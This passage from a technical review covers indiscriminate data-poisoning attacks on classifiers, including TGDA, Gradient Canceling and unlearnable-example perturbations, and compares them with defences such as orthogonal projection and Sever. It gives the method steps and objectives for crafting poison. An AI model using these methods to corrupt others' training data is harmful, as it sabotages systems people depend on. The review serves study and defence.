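| MNIST 1–7, pixels up to 2 | 0.12 | 6.25 | 3.6 |
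| Dogfish, with sanitization | 0.12 | 5.14 | 4.3 |
| MNIST 1–7, ten rounds of copies | 0.12 | 4.55 | 8.1 |
| MNIST 4–9 | 0.14 | 4.44 | 6.6 |
| Enron, with sanitization | 0.11 | 1.18 | 25.6 |

The damage generally grows as Sep/SD falls, even though the constraint set stays about the same size relative to the gap between the classes. The first and third rows are the most comparable because both start from the same digits, and the less separated version lost more than twice as much accuracy. This suggests that class separation has its own effect, but the evidence is thin and the rows differ in other ways, including the use of a defence in two of them.

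Suya and colleagues also changed separation by changing the features. They trained two neural networks on CIFAR-10, the small LeNet and the deeper ResNet18, and saved ResNet18 at several points during training. They used each version to extract features from pictures of trucks and ships, trained a linear classifier on those features and poisoned the classifier's training data. The deeper network and longer training gave higher Sep/SD, higher Sep/Size and a smaller error increase. The correlation between the error increase and each metric was −0.98.

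In that experiment, the networks' training data included the trucks and ships that the linear classifier had to tell apart. Suya and colleagues repeated it with both classes left out of that data, which is closer to how a customer would use someone else's pretrained network. The correlation weakened to −0.66 for Sep/SD and −0.90 for Sep/Size. Among the ResNet18 versions alone, the correlations were −0.90 and −0.99.

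There were only a few feature extractors, and the two metrics tended to improve together, so the correlations are weak evidence of which metric matters more. The attacker could also set each feature to any value between its minimum and maximum in the clean data, in any combination, whereas a real attacker would need an image that produces the chosen features.

### Subgroups that are easy to attack

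A dataset that withstands indiscriminate attacks can still contain vulnerable subgroups. Rose and colleagues attacked a linear SVM on 1,430 synthetic datasets with two features, varying the distance between the class centres and the share of random labels. They divided each dataset into 16 clusters and treated the negative examples in each cluster as a subgroup. After excluding subgroups that the clean model already mostly misclassified, they had 12,317 left. They measured how difficult a subgroup was to attack by the smallest poisoning ratio that made the model misclassify half of it.

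On average, subgroups were easier to attack when the class centres were close together or the labels were noisy. In one poorly separated dataset, even the hardest subgroup shown required a poisoning ratio of only 3.5%. In a well-separated one, the ratios ranged from just over 5% to just under 36%, so separation protected some subgroups much better than others.

Neither a subgroup's size nor the clean model's accuracy or loss on it explained much of this variation. In one well-separated dataset, two subgroups were similar in size and distance from the boundary, and the clean model made no errors on either, but one required twice as much poison as the other. They differed in their position relative to the rest of the data. An attacker can tilt the boundary across a subgroup at the edge without crossing many other points, but if other negative examples surround the subgroup, the boundary has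 to cross them too, and their losses counteract the shift.

Rose and colleagues measure this with what they call the model loss difference. They look for a model that misclassifies at least half the subgroup while fitting the clean data as well as possible, then subtract the clean model's loss on the clean data from that model's loss on the same data. A small difference means that a model can misclassify the subgroup and still fit the clean data almost as well as the clean model does. The difference correlated strongly with attack difficulty on both the synthetic data and Adult. Part of the correlation may come from the method, since the attacks steer the SVM towards target models of this kind. The choice of target also affects the measured difficulty. For one subgroup, the attack needed 87 poisoned points with a good target and 647 with a poor one.

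On Adult, Rose and colleagues attacked 2,736 subgroups of people with low incomes who shared up to three characteristics, such as occupation, sex and relationship status. Among subgroups of similar size with no initial errors, the attack was easier when a larger share of people with the same characteristics had high incomes, because those people's labels already pushed the model towards the predictions the attacker wanted. But difficulty still varied widely among subgroups where this share was similar.

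Subgroups with similar descriptions could require very different amounts of poison. The attack needed a poisoning ratio of 7% for women in clerical jobs whose relationship status was "not in family", but only 2% for those listed as "unmarried". In the benchmark by Suya and colleagues, 3% poison added 3.2 percentage points to the overall error on Adult. An attacker with less poison than that could therefore make the SVM misclassify at least half of one subgroup, even though Adult counts as robust to indiscriminate attacks.

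## Experiments in which the poison itself is linearly separable

The attacks on linear classifiers insert a few points, often far from the clean data. Another kind of indiscriminate attack alters most or all of the training images, each by an amount too small to see, and leaves the labels correct. *Unlearnable Examples* (2021) gave these images their name. They are meant to stop companies from training models on people's photos without permission, so the attacker is the owner of the data. A network trained on the altered photos should do little better than random guessing on unaltered ones.

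Most of these methods change each pixel by at most 8/255, about 3% of its range. The constraint set is a small box around each clean image, so the attacker cannot use the distant points that do so much damage to a linear SVM. When the attacker alters every image, the poisoning ratio is undefined because there are no clean examples to divide by, so researchers report the perturbed share of the training set instead.

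### A linear pattern in the perturbations

Early methods used neural networks to design the perturbations. To make error-minimizing noise, the attacker alternates between training a network on the perturbed images and adjusting the perturbations to lower its loss, until the network has almost nothing left to learn. Other methods instead use adversarial examples, which raise a trained network's loss.

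Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, found that these perturbations are linearly separable or close to it. They trained a linear model on the perturbations alone, each labelled with its image's label. The model fitted 100% of the perturbations from most of the attacks and 91.5% from the remaining one, but only 49.9% of the clean CIFAR-10 images. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 3,072 numbers each, so a linear model could not have fitted arbitrary labels this well.

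Yu and colleagues conclude that the perturbations act as shortcuts, features that predict the label in the training data but not in new data. For example, a network can learn to recognise cows by the grass behind them and then miss a cow on a beach. A network trained on poisoned images can similarly learn the label from the perturbation, which is absent from clean test images.

Such small changes are enough because they add up over thousands of pixel values. *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples* (Zhu, Yu and Gao, 2023) gave each CIFAR-10 class its own random pattern of +8/255 and −8/255 values, and used the ten patterns as the weights of a linear classifier. The pattern added to an image raises the score of the correct class by 3,072 × (8/255)², or about 3.0. If pixel values are typically 0.5, the original image changes that score by only about 0.9 in either direction, because the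 weights have random signs and the contributions of different pixels largely cancel. The classifier labelled 49,963 of the 50,000 perturbed images correctly, whereas a linear model trained on the clean images fitted only 46.5% of them.

Zhu and colleagues also prove that this kind of noise makes the whole training set exactly linearly separable with a probability of at least

1 − NC(2e^(−dε²/18) + e^(−d/32))

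for N images, C classes, d input numbers and changes of size ε. For CIFAR-10 this value is negative, so the theorem guarantees nothing. With the same number of images and classes, a 95% guarantee requires about 307,000 input numbers, as in a colour image of 320 by 320 pixels. For small images, the evidence is therefore experimental.

### Building the poison from a linear pattern

The linear pattern could have been a by-product of attacks that worked for some other reason. To test this, Yu and colleagues made linearly separable noise without a network or the images. They assigned each class to a corner of a high-dimensional cube and drew random points around that corner. They then enlarged each coordinate of a point into an 8×8-pixel patch, scaled the resulting noise down to an average change of about 6/255, and added it to an image of that class. Generating the noise for CIFAR-10 took less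 than three seconds, compared with about an hour for error-minimizing noise.

Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Perturbation-Induced Linearization*, used a linear classifier to design the noise. They trained it on clean images, then adjusted each perturbation so that the classifier could predict the label from the perturbation alone and could learn little from the rest of the image. The first aim accounted for nearly all of the poison's effect. A network trained on the perturbed images reached 90.7% accuracy on clean ones without the first aim, but only 13.1% without the second.

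The table shows the clean test accuracy of ResNet-18, a deep network for images, after training on clean data and on fully perturbed data. The two groups trained their networks differently, so each result has its own clean baseline.

| Dataset | Random guessing | Yu and colleagues: clean | Yu and colleagues: perturbed | Liu and colleagues: clean | Liu and colleagues: perturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
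| SVHN (house numbers) | about 10% | 96.2% | 8.0% | 95.6% | 15.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 94.7% | 13.5% | 92.1% | 12.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 1% | 74.8% | 9.0% | 72.7% | 2.1% |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | 1% | 79.7% | 11.0% | 66.0% | 2.3% |

On CIFAR-10, the synthetic noise increased the error by 81 percentage points. The larger ResNet-50 was not consistently more or less accurate than ResNet-18. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 14.9% with the noise from Yu and colleagues and 20.3% with the noise from Liu and colleagues, but on CIFAR-100 it was slightly less accurate than ResNet-18 with both types of noise.

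Yu and colleagues call linear separability a sufficient condition for such an attack, but another of their experiments contradicts this. When they gave each pixel its own value instead of using patches, the noise was still separable, yet the networks remained accurate on clean images. Training included random crops and flips, which probably disrupted the fine-grained pattern. The noise therefore also has to remain effective after the victim processes the images.

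Liu and colleagues tested more directly whether networks use the perturbation instead of the picture. They added perturbations from randomly chosen training images to clean test images. In 96.4% of cases, the network predicted the perturbation's label, whatever the picture showed.

### Effective perturbations that are not separable

Linear separability is not necessary for a poison to work either. Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2023), in *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?*, repeated the linear test with more kinds of perturbation and found that autoregressive perturbations were an exception. A linear model fitted only 39.6% of them, compared with 53.9% of clean images, yet they reduced ResNet-18's accuracy from 94.4% to 13.8%.

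*Autoregressive Perturbations for Data Poisoning* (2022) describes how to generate this noise without training a network, using fixed rules that calculate each pixel's value from its neighbours. A simplified case with two pixels shows why a linear model can miss such a pattern. Suppose that in class A the second pixel is always the opposite of the first, giving the perturbations (1, −1) and (−1, 1), while in class B the pixels are equal, giving (1, 1) and (−1, −1). No straight line separates the two classes. A network can easily tell them apart by adding the pixels, which gives 0 for class A and either 2 or −2 for class B.

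A small two-layer convolutional network can separate the real autoregressive perturbations. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues therefore suggest that effective perturbations need to be simple but not necessarily linear. The survey *SoK* (2026) likewise lists linearly separable noise as one kind of shortcut, alongside autoregressive noise and class-specific blurring.

Perturbations that are linearly separable by themselves can poison a training set without making the perturbed images exactly linearly separable. A linear model fitted 100% of one set of adversarial perturbations but only 62.4% of the images that contained them, and ResNet-18 trained on those images had 8.0% accuracy. Zhu and colleagues found something similar with the noise from *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022), which can withstand some adversarial training (training on images altered to raise the model's loss). A linear model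 fitted 78.5% of the perturbed images, and a deep network trained on them was only 25.3% accurate on clean images.

### Removing the pattern with a linear model

If a linear model can find the shortcut, it can also help to remove it. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues do this in four steps, which they call orthogonal projection:

- Train logistic regression on the perturbed images, which gives one weight vector per class.
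- Convert these vectors into perpendicular directions of length 1, the columns of a matrix Q.
- Remove each image's component along those directions, replacing x with x − QQᵀx.
- Train the deep network on the resulting images.

For CIFAR-10, this removes ten of the 3,072 dimensions. The table gives ResNet-18's accuracy on clean test images, with adversarial training for comparison.

| Training images | No defence | Orthogonal projection | Adversarial training |
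|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94.4% | 90.2% | 87.2% |
| One random pattern per class | 10.0% | 90.4% | 86.4% |
| Synthetic noise of Yu and colleagues | 25.8% | 88.0% | 86.2% |
| Error-minimizing noise, different for each image | 24.6% | 65.2% | 85.6% |
| Adversarial examples | 8.0% | 14.7% | 85.3% |
| Autoregressive noise | 13.8% | 13.0% | 84.1% |

The second and third rows are strong evidence that the linear pattern caused the failure, since removing ten directions restored most of the accuracy. The method does not work on autoregressive noise, which has no linear pattern. It also does little against the adversarial examples, although their perturbations are separable, because logistic regression has to find them within complete images. *Nonlinear Transformations Against Unlearnable Datasets* (2024) uses non-linear transformations of the images to deal with such cases.

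Projection removes one direction per class, which can lower accuracy substantially when there are many classes. On CIFAR-100, it reduced the accuracy of a network trained on clean images from 74.1% to 26.8%. Some linear patterns are easier to remove. Liu and colleagues found that converting the training images to greyscale raised accuracy to 82.8% with the noise from Yu and colleagues, but only to 17.0% with their own noise.

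A network that fails on clean images may still have learned something about their content. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues kept the features that poisoned networks had learned and retrained only the last, linear layer on 5,000 clean images. After poisoning with adversarial examples, accuracy reached 70.0%, compared with 36.0% for a network with random features. After poisoning with the synthetic noise from Yu and colleagues, it reached only 43.3%, so this shortcut prevented much more of the useful learning.

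### How much of the data the attacker must alter

These attacks lose most of their effect if a modest share of the images stays clean. When Yu and colleagues perturbed 80% of CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 reached 86.3% accuracy, almost the same as the 86.5% it reached when trained on only the clean 20%. The model learned almost nothing from the perturbed images but still learned from the clean ones. With Liu and colleagues' noise on 90% of the images, accuracy was still 77.0%. *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) identifies this loss of effect as the most important weakness of existing methods.

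Liu and colleagues explain it with gradients. If the average gradients of the clean and perturbed images are perpendicular, then to a first approximation, a training step on the perturbed images does not change the loss on the clean ones. The gradients they measured were nearly perpendicular after ten epochs (passes through the data), but for several attacks they pointed in almost the same direction after the first epoch. Their theorem requires the gradients to be perpendicular throughout training, so its assumption does not hold for those attacks.

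By contrast, 3% poison raised a linear SVM's error on Enron by about 32 percentage points. A flexible network can use the perturbation to classify images that contain it and still classify other images by their normal content, while a linear classifier has less freedom to do both. But the experiments are not a fair test of that difference, because the attacker on Enron could also choose false labels and extreme feature values.

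The share of altered images within a class matters more than the share of the whole dataset. When Yu and colleagues perturbed every image in one CIFAR-10 class, accuracy fell to 2.7% on that class and stayed at 94.7% on the other nine. In a dataset of faces, they perturbed the photos of 50 of the 10,575 people. The network recognised those 50 people in 13.6% of new photos, compared with more than 80% for everyone else. The result resembles a successful subpopulation attack, which greatly harms accuracy on the targeted group and has little or no effect on the rest.

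### Linear models on the same data

A deep network has enough capacity to classify the pictures properly, but ordinary training doesn't force it to when an easier rule also fits the labels. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work that found networks first learn functions closely related to the linear features of the data. A linear shortcut may therefore reduce the training loss before the network has learned much about the pictures.

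Liu and colleagues go further and argue that the poison makes the network itself more linear, though their evidence is indirect. They altered test images slightly in the direction that raises the loss and treated a larger fall in accuracy as a sign of linearity. With half the training images perturbed, a change of 1/255 per pixel in the test images lowered the network's accuracy by 44.4 points, compared with 28.0 for a network trained only on clean images. But a network can be sensitive to small changes without being linear. The poisoned network also had 89.7% accuracy on unaltered test images, so whatever the test measured had not yet greatly reduced accuracy on those images.

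Linear models readily learn the same shortcut. Zhu and colleagues found that error-minimizing noise of only 2/255 raised a linear model's training accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 46.5% to 93.2%, and noise of 8/255 raised it to 99.99%. Most of that improvement must come from the perturbations, so the model would probably do badly on clean images too, although training accuracy does not measure that.

However, the network has more accuracy to lose. According to Liu and colleagues, a linear classifier gets only about 40% of clean CIFAR-10 images right, so it would lose about 30 percentage points if it fell to random guessing, while ResNet-18 would lose more than 80.

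## Experiments comparing linear models, neural networks and random forests

A fair comparison of model families needs the same data, the same poisoning ratio and equally good attacks. Equally good attacks are the hardest to achieve, because it is much easier for an attacker to calculate how a poisoned point will change a linear model than how it will change a neural network.

### Flexible and restricted versions of the same learner

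*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* comes closest to a like-for-like comparison. The researchers ran indiscriminate attacks on two tasks: telling eights from nines in MNIST, and telling one celebrity's photographs from those of five others. For the digits, they trained each model on 500 clean images, used 1,000 others to design the poison and tested on 1,000 more. They added at most 125 poisoned images, which they report as 20% of the whole training set and which equals 25% of the number of clean images. They averaged the results over ten random splits.

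They attacked four kinds of learner directly, each in two versions that differed only in regularization.

| Learner | Boundary | Low complexity | High complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | Straight | C = 0.01 | C = 100 |
| Logistic regression | Straight | C = 0.01 | C = 10 |
| Ridge classifier | Straight | α = 100 | α = 10 |
| SVM with RBF kernel | Curved | C = 1 | C = 100 |

A ridge classifier fits the labels +1 and −1 by linear regression with a penalty on large weights. A higher α means stronger regularization because α multiplies that penalty, while a higher C means weaker regularization because C multiplies the training loss.

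The high-complexity version of each learner was more vulnerable. The difference was statistically significant for all four learners on the digits, and for all but logistic regression (p = 0.10) on the faces.

Regularization matters for the SVM because the parameter C limits how much each training example, including the poisoned ones, can influence the model. The final weight vector is a sum of the training examples, each multiplied by its label and by a number between 0 and C. C is 10,000 times as large for the high-complexity linear SVM as for the low-complexity one.

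This result seems to contradict Koh and colleagues' warning that strong regularization can make a linear classifier more susceptible to poisoning. The size of the training set may explain the difference. With 500 images of 784 pixels each, the clean data leave many combinations of weights undetermined, and weak regularization lets poisoned images determine them. When clean images far outnumber pixels, an attacker has less freedom to influence the weights.

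The RBF kernel SVM handles remote points differently from the linear models. It scores an input by its similarity to training examples, which it calculates as

exp(−γ‖x − x′‖²)

with γ = 0.01 on the digits. Two identical images have a similarity of 1, and two images with a squared distance of 100 have a similarity of 0.37. For an all-black and an all-white image, the squared distance is 784 and the similarity is only 0.0004. A very remote poisoned image therefore has almost no effect on the scores of ordinary digits, whereas in a linear SVM it can add a large vector to the weights.

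The paper concludes that non-linear models are generally more robust than linear ones. It also advises defenders to prefer less complex models, but only when choosing between versions of the same learner. The researchers warn against comparing their measure of complexity across learners, so a strongly regularized linear SVM is not necessarily safer than a weakly regularized kernel SVM.

### Random forests and networks under borrowed attacks

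The researchers could not attack random forests with this method, because it requires a model whose parameters change smoothly as the attacker adjusts a poisoned image. They also considered efficient indiscriminate attacks on neural networks an open problem. So they designed poison for the eight models in the table and added it to the training data of other models. These included forests of 100 trees, networks with two hidden layers of 200 units, and a convolutional network, which scans an image with small filters.

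Random forests were quite robust, and so were neural networks when the poison was designed against strongly regularized linear models. The researchers suggest that high-capacity models can fit outliers without changing how they classify other examples. For example, a decision tree can give an unusual image its own leaf. Consistent with this explanation, poison images designed against strongly regularized models were visibly distorted, while those designed against weakly regularized ones had hardly changed.

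However, the forests were never tested against an attack designed for them. Calzavara and colleagues' later work on decision trees shows that such attacks are possible. The poison also did the most harm when the victim and the model it was designed for had similar levels of regularization, so a poor match may account for some of the forests' apparent robustness.

Although the forests resisted poisoning in the same study, slight changes to test digits fooled them easily. One tree checked whether a pixel value was above 0.002, and the attacker only had to raise it from 0 to 0.028.

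### Why a network is harder to attack

To improve a poisoned image gradually, an indiscriminate attacker has to predict how a small change in it would alter the weights at the end of training. For a model with a single minimum, the attacker can calculate this with a formula based on the second derivatives of the loss. The matrix of second derivatives has about 62 million entries for logistic regression on the ten MNIST digits, which has 7,850 parameters, and would have more than 100 trillion for ResNet-18, which has about 11 million parameters. Training a network can also end at many different sets of weights, so the formula describes only small changes around one of them.

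Attacks that predate *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2022) either relied on convex losses or produced poisoned images one at a time. The paper tested several of them on the full MNIST dataset with 3% poison. The back-gradient attack, which had been effective with 1,000 training images in its original tests, took 2,153 hours (about 90 days) against a small convolutional network and reduced the network's accuracy by 0.09 percentage points.

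With the poisoning ratio fixed at 3%, two older attacks on ones and sevens became weaker as the training set grew. Experiments with 500 images may therefore show more damage than the same attacks would cause on the full dataset.

Networks were much less sensitive than logistic regression to mislabelled images. Logistic regression lost 1.52 points when 3% of such images were added. The two networks lost only about 0.1 points each, even when there were as many mislabelled images as clean ones.

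### The TGDA attack

Lu and colleagues treat poisoning as a game in which the attacker moves first and the victim responds. Their method is called total gradient descent ascent (TGDA), and it works as follows:

- A generator network takes some of the clean images and their labels and produces altered images, which keep the correct labels.
- The attacker adjusts the generator to raise the victim's loss on validation images, taking into account how the victim's weights will respond.
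- The victim takes 20 training steps on the clean and altered images, and the cycle repeats.
- At the end, the researchers train a new victim from scratch on the clean images and the final poison, and measure its test accuracy.

If P is the poison, w the victim's weights, f the training loss and ℓ the validation loss, the attacker's direction in the second step is

−(∂²f/∂P∂w)(∂²f/∂w²)⁻¹(∂ℓ/∂w)

The method calculates this product without writing out the matrix of second derivatives. The generator also produces all the poisoned images at once, so a higher poisoning ratio doesn't make the attack slower.

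With 3% poison on MNIST, TGDA lowered accuracy by 2.79 points for logistic regression, 1.50 for a fully connected network and 1.11 for a convolutional network. All three drops were smaller than the poisoning ratio. Lu and colleagues concluded that neural networks are generally more robust, and convolutional networks even more so. When the attacker took 20 steps for each step by the victim, the drops grew to 3.06 points for logistic regression and 1.71 for the fully connected network, but the attack took about ten times as much computation.

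The researchers also tested each set of poison on the other two models. The table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points.

| Poison designed for | Logistic regression | Fully connected network | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 2.79 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| Fully connected network | 0.13 | 1.50 | 0.62 |
| Convolutional network | 3.22 | 1.47 | 1.11 |

Poison designed for logistic regression hardly affected the networks, which agrees with the transfer results in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*. But poison designed for the fully connected network (second row) hardly affected logistic regression either, and someone who saw only that row would have ranked logistic regression as the most robust of the three models. A forest's resistance to poison designed for another model is therefore weak evidence that it would resist an attack designed for it. Poison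 designed for the convolutional network (third row) harmed logistic regression more than poison designed for logistic regression did, so a convolutional network could be a good choice for an attacker who does not know the victim's model.

### Gradient Canceling

Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, first measured how bad a model could become if an attacker overwrote its weights directly. Changing the convolutional network's weights by half their overall size lowered its accuracy by 24.8 points. The TGDA poisoning attack had changed them by 74% of their size but lowered accuracy by only 1.1 points. Much worse models therefore existed at a similar distance from the clean one, but it remained to be shown whether poisoned data could produce them.

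Their attack, Gradient Canceling, starts from such a damaged model and works backwards:

- Overwrite the weights of a clean model to obtain a target model with low accuracy.
- Calculate the average gradient of the clean data at the target.
- Take a random sample of clean images and adjust their pixels, but not their labels, until their gradients cancel the clean gradient.
- Train a new model on the clean and poisoned images.

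At a poisoning ratio ε, the third step minimises

½‖g(clean) + ε·g(poison)‖²

where g is the average gradient at the target. Hoang's single cancelling example relies on the same principle, and the method refines the KKT attack on linear models. The attacker does not have to simulate training at every step, which makes the problem much easier. As in Hoang's theorem, training from scratch may not reach the target, so the researchers report the accuracy after retraining.

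### The poisoning threshold

Some target models need a minimum amount of poison. For logistic regression, this follows from the lower limit of about −0.28 on the dot product of an example's gradient with the target weights w. If the clean data have a positive dot product, the poisoned examples can cancel it only when the poisoning ratio is at least

τ = w·g(clean) / 0.28

Below this threshold, no set of poisoned examples can make the gradient zero at the target. Lu and colleagues call a target above its threshold "poisoning reachable". Linear regression has no such threshold, so Hoang's attack on it needs only one poisoned example.

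One experiment tested the formula on 200 points in four clusters, which logistic regression classified with 100% accuracy before poisoning. The attack reduced accuracy to 0% only when the poisoning ratio reached the threshold for the chosen target.

The threshold depends on the target model's confidence as well as its predictions. If a target puts every clean example on the wrong side of the boundary with a score of 2, an attacker needs about 6.3 poisoned examples for each clean one to produce it. Dividing all the target's weights by 10 leaves every prediction wrong but lowers the threshold to 0.40, and dividing them by 100 lowers it to 0.036. A high threshold for one target therefore does not protect the victim's accuracy, because an attacker can aim for a less confident model that makes the same mistakes.

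The formula is also less exact for ten classes and for networks, where exceeding the threshold is necessary but may not be sufficient. Lu and colleagues report thresholds from the two-class formula because these predicted their results better. For MNIST logistic regression, that formula gives 1.15, about four times the threshold they prove for ten classes. Both values are far above 0.03, but 3% poison still did great damage because the trained model moved part of the way towards the target.

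### MNIST with 3% poison

The table lists errors calculated from the published accuracies. "Any pixels" means that the poisoned images could contain values outside the range of real images. For the rows marked "valid pixels", Lu and colleagues clipped the poison to the range of the clean data.

| Model | Attack | Clean error | Error after | Error increase (points) | Final/initial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
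| Logistic regression | TGDA | 7.65% | 10.44% | 2.79 | 1.4 |
| Fully connected network | TGDA | 1.96% | 3.46% | 1.50 | 1.8 |
| Convolutional network | TGDA | 0.87% | 1.98% | 1.11 | 2.3 |
| Logistic regression | Gradient Canceling, any pixels | 7.65% | 30.62% | 22.97 | 4.0 |
| Fully connected network | Gradient Canceling, any pixels | 1.96% | 8.06% | 6.10 | 4.1 |
| Convolutional network | Gradient Canceling, any pixels | 0.87% | 10.42% | 9.55 | 12.0 |
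| Logistic regression | Gradient Canceling, valid pixels | 7.65% | 18.93% | 11.28 | 2.5 |
| Fully connected network | Gradient Canceling, valid pixels | 1.96% | 5.21% | 3.25 | 2.7 |
| Convolutional network | Gradient Canceling, valid pixels | 0.87% | 6.74% | 5.87 | 7.7 |

Logistic regression has the largest error increase in all three sets of results. But the convolutional network is the most vulnerable as measured by the ratio of final to initial error. Under Gradient Canceling with any pixel values allowed, it makes 12 times as many mistakes as before poisoning, compared with four times for logistic regression.

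Both networks have a lower final error than logistic regression after the same attack. When the attack uses only valid pixel values, both poisoned networks make fewer errors than logistic regression trained on clean data.

Suya and colleagues quote several of these results but attribute one to the wrong paper. They give the convolutional network a clean error of 0.8% and error increases of 1.1 points from TGDA and 9.6 from Gradient Canceling, which match the original papers apart from rounding. They also cite the TGDA paper for a rise in logistic regression's error from 7.7% to 30.6%, but that paper's figure is 10.4%, and the 30.6% comes from Gradient Canceling.

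The mistake exaggerates the gap between the two models. Comparing logistic regression's 22.97 points with the network's 1.11 makes the linear model look about 21 times as vulnerable. With Gradient Canceling on both, the ratio is 2.4, or 1.9 with valid pixels.

Even the results from Gradient Canceling are not fully comparable across models, because the targets were not equally damaging. The target for logistic regression had lost 70.9 points of accuracy, compared with 20.0 for the fully connected network and 24.8 for the convolutional one. With 3% poison, the three trained models' accuracy losses were 32%, 30% and 39% of their targets' losses, respectively. When the poison was as large as the clean dataset, the convolutional network lost 23.8 points, almost as much as its target. A more damaging target might have produced a larger loss, but it would also have had a higher threshold.

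Lu and colleagues also ran Gradient Canceling with models poisoned by TGDA as the targets. The targets for logistic regression, the fully connected network and the convolutional network had lost 9.0, 5.5 and 4.8 points, so their losses were closer together than those of the earlier targets. At 3% poison, Gradient Canceling made the three models lose 2.66, 1.39 and 0.98 points. Logistic regression still had the largest error increase, but how much larger depends heavily on the targets.

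### Why a failed attack does not prove robustness

The results for the convolutional network on MNIST show how much estimated robustness can depend on the attack. Every row uses the same clean data and 3% poisoning ratio.

| Attack | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|
| False labels | 0.01 |
| Back-gradient | 0.09 |
| TGDA | 1.11 |
| Gradient Canceling, valid pixels | 5.87 |
| Gradient Canceling, any pixels | 9.55 |
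| Gradient Canceling, any pixels, target weights halved | 12.03 |

In 2022, TGDA caused this network a loss of only 1.1 points with 3% poison. A year later, Gradient Canceling raised the loss to 9.6 points. Some of that increase comes from allowing impossible pixel values, but with valid ones the loss was still more than five times what TGDA had caused. The convolutional network lost less than the fully connected one under TGDA but more under Gradient Canceling, which undermines the earlier conclusion that its design made it more robust.

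The last row differs from the one above it only in the target. Halving the target's weights did not change its accuracy but lowered its threshold from 0.98 to 0.42. It also nearly doubled logistic regression's loss, from 22.97 to 44.11 points, so the linear result in the main comparison was not a worst case either.

The damage an attack causes is only a lower limit on the worst possible damage, and the upper limits for networks can be even looser than the min-max bound for linear models. Suya and colleagues cite a defence that trains 1,200 models on separate parts of MNIST and combines their votes. With 1% poison, it could not guarantee a correct prediction for any test image. But the Gradient Canceling attack with 3% poison left an undefended network about 90% accurate.

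### Deeper networks

Larger networks lost more accuracy on more difficult images than the small ones did on MNIST. TinyImageNet contains small photographs, and ResNet-34 is a deeper version of ResNet-18. The poisoning ratio is again 3%.

| Data and model | Clean error | Error increase, TGDA (points) | Error increase, Gradient Canceling (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional network | 30.56% | 4.29 | Not reported |
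| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 5.05% | 5.54 | 13.73 |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet-34 | 33.35% | 4.42 | 13.22 |

On CIFAR-10, TGDA reduced the accuracy of the higher-capacity ResNet-18 slightly more than that of the small network. ResNet-18's error roughly doubled, while the small network's rose by 14%. ResNet-18 was still far more accurate after the attack, with an error of 10.6% compared with 34.9%. On MNIST, the more accurate models had smaller error increases under TGDA, so higher accuracy was not consistently associated with a smaller or larger increase across the two datasets.

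Neither paper tested a linear model on CIFAR-10. But even when Gradient Canceling raises ResNet-18's error to 18.8%, the network is still far more accurate than a linear classifier is on clean images.

### Defences on the same models

Lu and colleagues tested Sever, a defence that removes training examples with unusual gradients. On MNIST with 3% poison and poisoned images limited to valid pixel values, Sever reduced logistic regression's accuracy loss from 11.28 to 9.66 percentage points, the fully connected network's from 3.25 to 2.26 and the convolutional network's from 5.87 to 4.36. Logistic regression still lost the most accuracy and the fully connected network the least.

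When the poisoned images could contain any pixel values, they did more damage but were easier to remove. Sever cut logistic regression's loss from 22.79 to 12.81 points, which was still more than it lost to the clipped images without any defence.

Deep Partition Aggregation, the defence that takes a vote among models trained on separate parts of the data, suits logistic regression better than the networks in this experiment. With 1,200 parts, each model trains on only a few dozen images. The table compares how much the defence reduces performance on clean data with the damage from 0.8% poison with no defence.

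| Model | Accuracy lost to the defence on clean data (points) | Accuracy lost to the attack without the defence (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 1.02 | 8.25 |
| Fully connected network | 3.39 | 2.25 |
| Convolutional network | 3.60 | 2.77 |

For both networks, the defence reduces accuracy more than the attack it is meant to stop. This is consistent with Wang and colleagues' argument that the defence works best for models that can learn from little data. The defence could still be worthwhile for a network if stronger attacks exist.

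### Class separation in a network's features

Sep/SD is defined for linear classifiers with two classes. To apply it to ten classes, Suya and colleagues compared each class with each of the other nine and used the lowest value. They did not combine the other nine because doing so made CIFAR-10 appear about as well separated as MNIST, even though a small convolutional network was about 70% accurate on CIFAR-10 and over 99% on MNIST.

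For linear models on all ten MNIST digits, lower separation went with greater damage. A linear SVM had a Sep/SD of 2.23 and its error rose by 8.0 points, while logistic regression had a Sep/SD of 1.15 and its error rose by 22.9 points. But the two results come from different attacks, and the SVM also had a defence that removed suspicious data, so the difference in separation may not explain the difference in damage.

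Suya and colleagues extend the metrics to a neural network by treating its last layer as a linear classifier and everything before it as a feature extractor. They train the network on clean data, pass clean images through the extractor and measure the separation of the resulting features. They use the range of each feature in the clean data as the constraint set.

| Data and network | Attack | Clean error | Error increase (points) | Sep/SD | Sep/Size |
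|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small convolutional network | TGDA | 0.8% | 1.1 | 4.58 | 0.10 |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional network | TGDA | 31.0% | 4.3 | 0.24 | 0.01 |
| MNIST, small convolutional network | Gradient Canceling | 0.8% | 9.6 | 4.58 | 0.10 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Gradient Canceling | 4.8% | 13.7 | 6.36 | 0.24 |

The first two rows compare similar networks, and the metrics work as expected there, since CIFAR-10 has lower separation and a larger absolute increase in error. But two datasets are very little evidence, and the agreement depends on how damage is measured. Relative to its initial value, the error rose by 14% on CIFAR-10 and more than doubled on MNIST, so MNIST looks more vulnerable by this measure even though it is better separated.

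The last two rows compare different designs. ResNet-18's features are better separated than those of the small MNIST network, and the constraint set is smaller relative to the gap between classes. By these metrics ResNet-18 should be less vulnerable, but it lost more accuracy. Suya and colleagues acknowledge that their metrics cannot explain this difference, although they note that the attacks may not be close to the worst case.

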